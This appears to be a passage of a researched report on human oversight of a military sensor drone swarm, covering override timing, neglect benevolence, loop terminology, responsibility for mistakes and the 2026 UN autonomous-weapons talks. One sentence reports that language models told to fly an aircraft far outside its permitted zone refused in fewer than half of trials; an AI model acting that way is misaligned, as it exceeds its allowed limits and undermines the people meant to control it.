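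Switching attention also takes time, even if nobody makes a mistake. In the capture-the-flag experiment by Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman, people lost time whenever they changed strategy. An OFFSET operator similarly reported that talking with colleagues required a change of context and then "re-submerging" into the virtual display. Suppose each override lasts 57 seconds, including the closer look, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to catch up with the rest of the swarm. Four overrides in a row would take more than five minutes, during which somebody could walk a long way up the stream bed.

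### When it helps to wait

A swarm can perform better if its operator leaves it alone for a short time after a command. The robots are still turning, spacing themselves out and reacting to each other, and a second command may interrupt these adjustments before they have done any good. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it settles. Fan-out calculations, by contrast, assume that a robot performs worse the longer its operator neglects it.

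Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. In simplified notation, let T(t) be the total time from now until the swarm settles into its new arrangement, if the operator gives the command t seconds from now. Neglect benevolence exists if:

T(t) < T(0) for some t > 0

The best moment for the command is the value of t that minimizes T(t). This total includes the wait, so delaying is worthwhile only if it shortens the swarm's settling time by more than the length of the wait. Nagavalli and colleagues proved that the effect exists in a class of linear systems, in which rates of change are proportional to quantities such as distance. They also provided an algorithm for finding the best moment.

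A simple linear system with a single drone shows how waiting can help. Suppose the drone's speed in metres per second is always one tenth of its distance in metres from its destination, so it slows down as it gets closer. It is 100 metres north of the barn, heading for a point 100 metres south of it, when the operator decides it should stop at the barn.

If the operator immediately orders the drone to stop at the barn, 100 metres away, it slows from 20 metres a second to 10. It keeps slowing, and takes 46 seconds to get within a metre of the barn. If the operator waits, the drone flies faster because its old destination is farther away, and it reaches the barn after 7 seconds. An order to stop there then takes effect almost at once, so T(0) is 46 seconds and T(7) is about 7. A real drone would need several metres to brake, but waiting would still save time.

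A person cannot easily make this calculation for a whole swarm. Hussein and colleagues call the algorithm complex because it has to work out how long the swarm would take to settle after commands given at different times. They suggest a rougher estimate based on the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are heading in the intended direction, and how well they are holding together.

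*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which people who had to change a swarm's shape learned to approximate the best moment to give the command. They did better when they could see the values the robots were trying to agree on. For the platoon, a small "settling" sign beside each group might be enough.

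Radio delay makes good timing harder, because the operator sees an old picture and the command arrives later still. In the 2012 experiment, delay made it harder for participants to search for targets with a swarm, and a predictive display helped to remove this effect. Walker and colleagues also found evidence of neglect benevolence, but operators used it in different ways and arrived at two equally successful strategies. Training every operator to wait a fixed number of seconds would therefore be a mistake.

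Software can also intervene too much. *Controlling the Swarm* (2026) compared two programs that steered a simulated swarm through eight leaders, with random disturbances and communication delays of up to a quarter of a second. One steered the leaders all the time, and the other only part of the time. The second program's leaders were active 71.3% of the time, and it used 12.9% less control effort and succeeded in 57 of 60 runs. The paper treats the second program's advantage in reliability as suggestive, which is fair with so few runs, but the saving in effort is clearer.

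Waiting is risky when a threat is moving. The truck travels another 15 metres every second that the operator waits for the drones to settle. The operator should let the swarm finish if it is only changing its patrol pattern, but should take control of the drone if the truck is 900 metres away.

### Moving one robot moves its neighbours

When an operator takes manual control of a robot, its neighbours' reflexes still respond to it. Suppose the north track section runs from 500 to 3,000 metres from the platoon, and each of its three drones tries to stay halfway between its two neighbours, or between its one neighbour and the nearest end of the section. They settle at 1,125, 1,750 and 2,375 metres. The operator takes control of the middle drone and flies it 250 metres farther north to look at the truck. The other two each move 125 metres north without an order.

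If the operator flies the middle drone off the track, the other two each move about 210 metres to fill the gap. This is useful if the drone will be away for ten minutes, but if it comes back after 30 seconds, the others have barely arrived before they have to return. An operator who keeps moving one drone back and forth will keep all three moving. The software could reserve the drone's place for a minute before letting its neighbours close the gap. The neighbours should keep avoiding collisions with it throughout.

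Shepherds use the same effect on purpose. A sheepdog moves a flock by changing position, and the sheep respond to the dog and to each other. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) built a virtual-reality version in which 24 participants used one helper robot to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals followed flocking rules like those of Reynolds and moved away when the helper came close.

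Participants tried two kinds of control. In one, they steered the helper continuously with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and the software handled the movement. For "drive", it calculated a position behind the flock:

helper's position = C − (R + d)u

Here C is the centre of the flock's outline, R is the distance from C to the farthest animal, d is extra clearance and u is the direction to the pen. The helper therefore stays outside the flock and pushes it towards the pen.

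In 90-second trials, participants penned an average of 20 animals with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. On a 21-point scale, they rated their workload 9.66 with the buttons and 11.87 with the joystick. The software had a considerable advantage because it had access to every animal's exact position and the pen's location, both of which a drone in a dark wood would have to estimate.

Participants penned fewer animals when the flock was loosely grouped. Yadav and colleagues also suggest that a loose flock affected joystick control more, but their statistical test showed no clear difference in its effect on the two kinds of control.

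A single straggler could distort the calculation. C is the average of the corners of the flock's outline, so an animal on the edge counts for more than one in the middle. Suppose the outline has six corners, five of them close together and the sixth at a straggler 60 metres away. The calculated centre moves 10 metres towards the straggler, and R grows to 50 metres. The helper then stands more than 50 metres from the calculated centre, which may be too far away to push the main flock. The researchers therefore left groups of fewer than three animals out of the centre calculation.

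An overridden drone can become a straggler of this kind. If the platoon's software calculates the centre of a group to move the group, it should leave out any drone the operator has taken control of. Otherwise, sending one drone for a closer look at the truck could shift a patrol 200 metres to the south of it.

The buttons produced much better results, but only 14 of the 24 participants preferred them. The other ten preferred the joystick, and one of them liked having control of the helper at all times. When asked for their ideal design, 14 participants suggested combining the two. Yadav and colleagues recommend adjustable settings or temporary direct control for cases such as a split flock. Their participants were mainly from a university and could not command the animals directly, whereas the platoon can command its drones. The results still support giving a robot a task first and steering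 it by hand only if that fails.

### Deciding when to take over

The time available limits overrides, but trust often determines whether the operator attempts one. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms With Varied Levels of Autonomy* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2019) studied trust in a simulated swarm searching for targets. A person directed the swarm in one version, a search program directed it in another, and the two shared control in the third. People could not easily see how well the swarm was performing, so they tended to base their decisions on its physical characteristics instead.

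This could lead the platoon's operator to intervene at the wrong times. An operator who judges drones by their formation will leave three in a neat line alone, even if all three are watching the same bend in the track, and may disrupt drones that are scattered unevenly over the wood but covering it well. A map showing when a robot last had a good view of each place is a better guide.

A second person could handle the override while the operator keeps watching the swarm. On the last OFFSET shift, two operators commanded the swarm together, each responsible for one side of their area. The researchers measured one operator's workload, which stayed in the normal range, and that operator felt that sharing the job had reduced it. The other reported a higher workload, partly from having to work out whether their own commands or their colleague's had caused events near the boundary. The system's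 log did not record who had issued each command.

If a second soldier is awake and has a tablet, the platoon could divide the work by robot instead of by area. The second soldier would take drone 9 and study the truck, and the operator would keep the other 39. Only one of them should be able to command drone 9 at a time, and both tablets should show who has control.

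## Human oversight and responsibility

A soldier can hold the tablet all night and still have no say in most of what the swarm does. People who write about military robots usually describe the human role by its relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses something, decides what to do and acts:

- In the loop: the machine cannot act until the person approves.
- On the loop: the machine acts by itself, while the person monitors it and can stop it.
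- Out of the loop: the machine acts and nobody can step in, or at least not in time.

"There is a human on the loop" means little unless the decision is specified, because the same operator's role changes from one decision to another. During a single night, the platoon's operator is in the loop when a drone requests permission to leave its area, on the loop when the tablet gives 30 seconds' notice that a fresh drone will replace one with a low battery, and out of the loop when a drone swerves around a branch.

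A person can also end up out of the loop for lack of time. Suppose a drone will leave its area to follow a van in 10 seconds unless the operator cancels. The operator is nominally on the loop, but if they need 5 seconds to notice a message and 15 to understand it, as in the takeover at 02:40, the drone leaves before they can decide whether to cancel.

### Human control and human judgment

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a term no treaty defines. Longo (2026) offers a usable version in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review written for a Dutch project on human-swarm teams: people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does. This applies when engineers design the system, during a mission, and when others review its use. Having a human in the loop does not meet this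 standard by itself.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the US standard. It requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations and notes that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association complained that the Pentagon had again failed to clarify it.

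"Control" suggests that a person can still affect a weapon after launching it, whereas a person can exercise "judgment" entirely before launch. For example, an officer may study a target carefully and then fire a missile that nobody can call back. The directive classes such a missile as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets while an operator can stop it, and other autonomous weapons need no further input once activated. These categories roughly match in, on and out of the loop, but the missile fits badly because a person is in the loop when choosing its target and out of the loop after firing.

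A flexible word has some merit, because a ship under missile attack has no time for the checks that should precede a planned air strike. But an inspector cannot test a design against "appropriate". Other parts of the directive are easier to test:

- A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.
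- Testers must analyse unexpected emergent behaviour, such as two drones that keep changing places in a stream bed.

The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the directive in 2026, but pressure on it is growing. Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that a presidential order in June sought to speed up adoption. A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it.

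### How a swarm without weapons affects the use of force

The platoon's robots cannot shoot anyone, but people may shoot because of what the robots report. Suppose the recognition software wrongly labels a truck "hostile". The operator, the platoon leader and an artillery officer each look at the picture, and each catches 80% of such mistakes. If their errors are independent, all three miss a wrong label 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If only the operator looks at the picture and the other two trust the label, the figure is 20%, even though three people are still in the chain.

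Omissions can be just as dangerous. A filter designed to find threats will tend to hide civilians because it correctly classifies them as harmless, but somebody has to weigh the likely harm to civilians before the artillery fires. Suppose two people are walking a goat home beside the track, and the filter suppresses the report because people with goats are rarely a threat. The platoon leader is correctly told that nobody is attacking, but also needs to know who else the artillery might hit, and the map shows a truck in an empty field without the two people nearby.

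The software should therefore prompt a fresh review of the evidence for each request for fire. It could show everything the robots saw within 300 metres of the target in the last 15 minutes, including suppressed scenes, and mark any ground no robot has viewed. Checking this might take 20 seconds, a small delay compared with the minute the platoon leader may need to decide.

Longo says that what operators see has already been filtered, fused, scored and prioritised, and warns that early design choices about what to show can become standard procedure. If the first version of the tablet displays only threats, the platoon's training and reporting forms may soon also leave out anything that isn't a threat, such as a goat.

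### Five conditions for real oversight

A person oversees a decision only if that person:

1. learns of the decision;
2. understands it, including the information behind it;
3. has time to respond;
4. can change the outcome; and
5. has the authority to do so.

If any of these is missing, the person may be present but isn't overseeing anything. Having all five still doesn't guarantee good oversight, because automation bias can lead the person to approve a decision without thinking about it.

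The four parts of the platoon's control system do very differently on this test:

| | Learns of it | Understands it | Has time | Can change it | Has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Afterwards, if at all | Usually | No | Only through settings chosen beforehand | Yes |
| Standing order | Yes | Yes at first, less so hours later | Yes, before dark | Yes, while the radio link works | Yes, within rules from above |
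| Filter | Not if it suppresses a report | Rarely | No | Only through settings or a request for raw pictures | Perhaps not |
| Override | Yes | If the picture is clear | Only for slower threats | Yes, while the link works | Over the robot, but not over the use of force |

A reflex fails most of the test when it runs, but it keeps the platoon's drone from crashing. The platoon occasionally loses the drone's view as a result.

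The operator meets all five conditions while writing a standing order. That one careful decision then governs many robots for a whole night, which individual approvals could not do. But by 04:00 the operator may not know whether the order still makes sense, and cannot change it for a drone that is out of contact.

The filter does worst at preserving human oversight, because an operator who never learns of a suppressed report cannot act on it, however much time or authority they have. The platoon still needs the filter, even though it will occasionally suppress a report of an intruder or civilian. If the supplier's engineers set the detection threshold and lock it, nobody in the platoon has authority over it. Somebody should be able to change the threshold, and everyone should know who that is.

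An override comes closest to full oversight and applies a person's judgment to the hardest case, while the other 39 robots get less attention. But the conditions for full oversight are split between two people. The operator may be the only person who has seen the driver's face, and only the platoon leader can call for fire. They have to talk, which takes time, and the operator has to be willing to object. Longo warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or dissent. One remedy is a "hold" button that stops a target report until the platoon leader has read the operator's reason and released the report.

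### Judgment exercised in advance

Commanders have always directed people they cannot see. A captain who sends a patrol into a valley for six hours does not approve each step, but is still considered to be in control of the company. The captain has chosen the task, the area, the limits and the time of return. A standing order for a swarm specifies the same things. If choosing them counts as human judgment when the patrol is made up of soldiers, it is hard to see why it would not count when the patrol is made up of drones.

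Advance judgment may even be better. Before dark, the operator is rested, has the map open and can consult the platoon leader or a lawyer. At 02:40 the same operator is tired, possibly frightened, and has 15 seconds to decide, so insisting on a human decision at the last moment may lead to a worse decision.

US policy is compatible with this view. Before the Pentagon approves the development of an autonomous weapon, the directive's reviewers must check that people can exercise judgment both in planning its use and in using it. Turkey took a similar position at UN talks in September 2026. According to an automatic UN transcript, Turkey understands the text under discussion to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human has already authorised. Those functions are close to the platoon's reflexes. Turkey added that the text should not be read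 as requiring constant direct control at every phase.

But the comparison with a patrol leaves out what the soldiers contribute. They know what the captain is trying to achieve, so they can act sensibly when their orders don't cover something. Unlike drones, they can also be tried in court. They can refuse to fire on a family, and must refuse a clearly illegal order. Software refuses much less dependably. When Ramos Silva and Burke told language models to fly an aircraft far outside its permitted zone, the models refused in fewer than half of the trials.

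Better software may reduce some of these differences. A strong language model could probably infer that a platoon leader who wants warning of vehicles on the track also wants to hear about armed men beside it, but it would be no more accountable for a mistake than simpler software.

Conditions also change after orders are issued. Suppose the platoon's orders contain 12 restrictions, and each has a 1% chance of going out of date each hour. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 12 still hold after eight hours is 0.99⁹⁶, or about 38%. A human patrol's orders go out of date just as quickly, but soldiers who watch a family leave a farmhouse may realise that the reason for avoiding it has gone.

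The captain's example justifies a good deal of delegation, though less than it first appears to. An order written before dark is a sensible way to decide where drones look and what they follow, because a mistake usually means only that they miss something, but it is a poor way to decide that whoever comes down the track at 03:00 is an enemy.

### Would a tethered swarm lose?

A swarm is tethered if it needs contact with a person before it may take certain actions, and untethered if it does not. The military argument for untethering is that an enemy can jam the link, that even with a perfect link the swarm must wait for a slow human, and that an enemy who gives up human approval will act sooner and keep acting under jamming. The conclusion is that the side that insists on approval will lose.

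Letting the swarm act before the operator takes over is right against an attack drone 25 seconds away, since the takeover alone takes 27 seconds. US policy already accepts a narrow version of this. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks. These weapons may target only objects such as missiles, not people, and an operator must be able to stop them.

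The argument against asking a person is weaker when the threat is slower. With the truck 2 kilometres away, the platoon has 106 seconds left after a takeover, so asking a person uses some warning time but doesn't determine who wins. A swarm without human control can also fail in other ways. Nobody can call it back when friendly troops enter the area, and a decoy that fools one drone may fool every drone running the same software.

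Jamming is a weaker reason to remove human approval from a sensor swarm than it seems. A jammed drone cannot get its reports through to warn the platoon, even if it no longer needs human approval.

Where a delay would matter, the operator can give permission in advance for a short time, which keeps most of the speed of autonomous action and much of the human judgment. For example, the operator could let a drone follow one particular truck up to a kilometre outside its area for five minutes and then return. If jamming starts in the second minute, the drone continues a task that a person approved a minute earlier.

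There is little public evidence that drone swarms fight better without a link to their human operators. Kyiv has not confirmed the reported test in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their own link, and the Swedish drone that chose its own target did so on a test range. Neither case pitted a swarm with a link against one without. Even if the belief that unlinked swarms win is wrong, it could do harm, because two armies that each expect the other to cut the link both have a reason to do so first.

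### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the platoon leader calls for artillery on the truck, which turns out to have been carrying farm workers. The software had labelled the truck "hostile", and the operator had passed on the thermal image with that label attached. An hour earlier, a ground robot had filmed the same truck being loaded with crates of vegetables, but the filter had suppressed the report.

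Longo expects the operator to be blamed for failures unless the organisation explicitly assigns responsibility to each role. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control, which protects the system and those who built it.

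The five conditions give a fairer way to divide responsibility. The operator never learned about the crates, so it makes no sense to blame them for the crates' absence. But an operator who had time to open the image and forwarded it without looking should be held responsible for that.

| Role | What this person could change | What this person should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to open the image, question the label and send it on | Forwarding a label without looking, if there was time to look |
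| Platoon leader | Whether to call for fire, and how long one operator keeps watch | Skipping checks that were possible, or relying on an exhausted operator |
| Designer | The threshold, the labels and what the tablet shows | Known faults that the designer neither fixed nor disclosed |
| Approving officials | Whether the army uses the system, and after what tests and training | Fielding it without realistic tests |

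The platoon leader decided to fire, and the law of war requires an attacker to take feasible precautions to verify the target. But the law generally judges that decision on the information available at the time, and a bad filter makes that information worse. The platoon leader may therefore have acted reasonably, while the operator never knew and the designer was not there. The workers are dead and perhaps nobody has committed a crime, which is an example of a "responsibility gap".

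Governments at least agree that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a draft UN provision to that effect and added that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. That is a good argument for giving operators more control and for blaming them less when they have none. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats, keep its personnel responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as for using it. In principle, then, designers and approving officials inside the department are responsible too, though contractors are a harder case.

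Investigators can divide responsibility this way only if the system records the version of the standing order, the filter's settings, what the tablet displayed and the scenes the filter suppressed. In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that negotiators had deleted a requirement for the effects of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. A filter that keeps no record of what it suppressed would not meet the traceability part of that requirement.

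Records also affect behaviour because operators, as Longo points out, anticipate how others will later judge them. If the platoon's operator expects an investigator to ask about every report that wasn't forwarded, the safest course is to forward them all, even reports of deer. The platoon leader then has the problem the filter was supposed to solve.

### The UN decision of 21 November 2026

The UN talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, its expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report that includes elements for a possible agreement. On 21 November the member states gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

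JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the main positions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, arguing that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

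The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, adds Israel to the opponents and says around 100 countries back binding rules. That count may be slightly high, since being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than backing the result. Some observers now want a process outside the convention, where one state could not block the rest. It might produce a stronger treaty, but the states that make many of the weapons could stay away.

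The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the UN want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. An August ICRC working paper also proposes limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, while a farm truck becomes one only if soldiers use it. Under this proposal, an autonomous weapon could not attack the truck on the north track even if it were full of soldiers, though a person could still decide to attack it.

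States have also argued over how to describe the human role. In March, ThePrint reported that an earlier draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". By September the wording was "control and human judgment". Greece told the United Nations meeting it could accept this because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had argued in January that the substance matters more than the term. That seems right, because Turkey accepted the September text while insisting that references to control and judgment create no new legal standard. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) similarly raises the possibility that states reached consensus on what these weapons are without really agreeing.

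### Which rules reach a sensor swarm

Most of this effort concerns weapons, so much of it passes the platoon's 40 robots by:

| Rule | Does it reach the swarm? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems |
| The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 | Probably, for a US platoon | They cover the department's AI capabilities in general |
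| The UN expert group's text | No | The swarm cannot engage a target |
| The law of war | Indirectly | It governs anyone who uses the swarm's reports to decide on an attack |
| Rules of engagement | Indirectly | They limit when the platoon leader may open fire |

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, which fairly describes the platoon's recognition software and filter. Because of the directive's exclusion, however, its requirements for testing and clear displays apply to that software on an armed drone but not on an unarmed drone that sends the same image to the same officer.

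If the swarm fed target positions directly into the artillery's computer, lawyers could argue that the swarm had become part of a weapon system. Even then, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected each target, so it would not need the special senior review. The directive also binds only one department, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

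The UN text describes the systems it covers by what they can do. According to the UN transcript, the chair explained that what a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter. If a soldier fitted a grenade to drone 9 and the software could choose whom to drop it on, the drone would fall within the UN description even if its maker had sold it as a camera drone.

The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked, as in "Attack those three trucks", and a category from which the machine picks, as in "Attack any armoured vehicle in this box". A weapon that carries out the second order without further human input counts as autonomous, even though a person wrote the order and drew the box. The US directive draws nearly the same line, although the governments agree on little else.

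Without waiting for an agreement in Geneva, an army could apply the directive's existing requirements for realistic testing, operator training and understandable displays to the swarm and any other unarmed system whose reports go to people who can order an attack. This would cost money and delay some purchases, but the platoon's filter would undergo the tests that the same software would already need on an armed drone.
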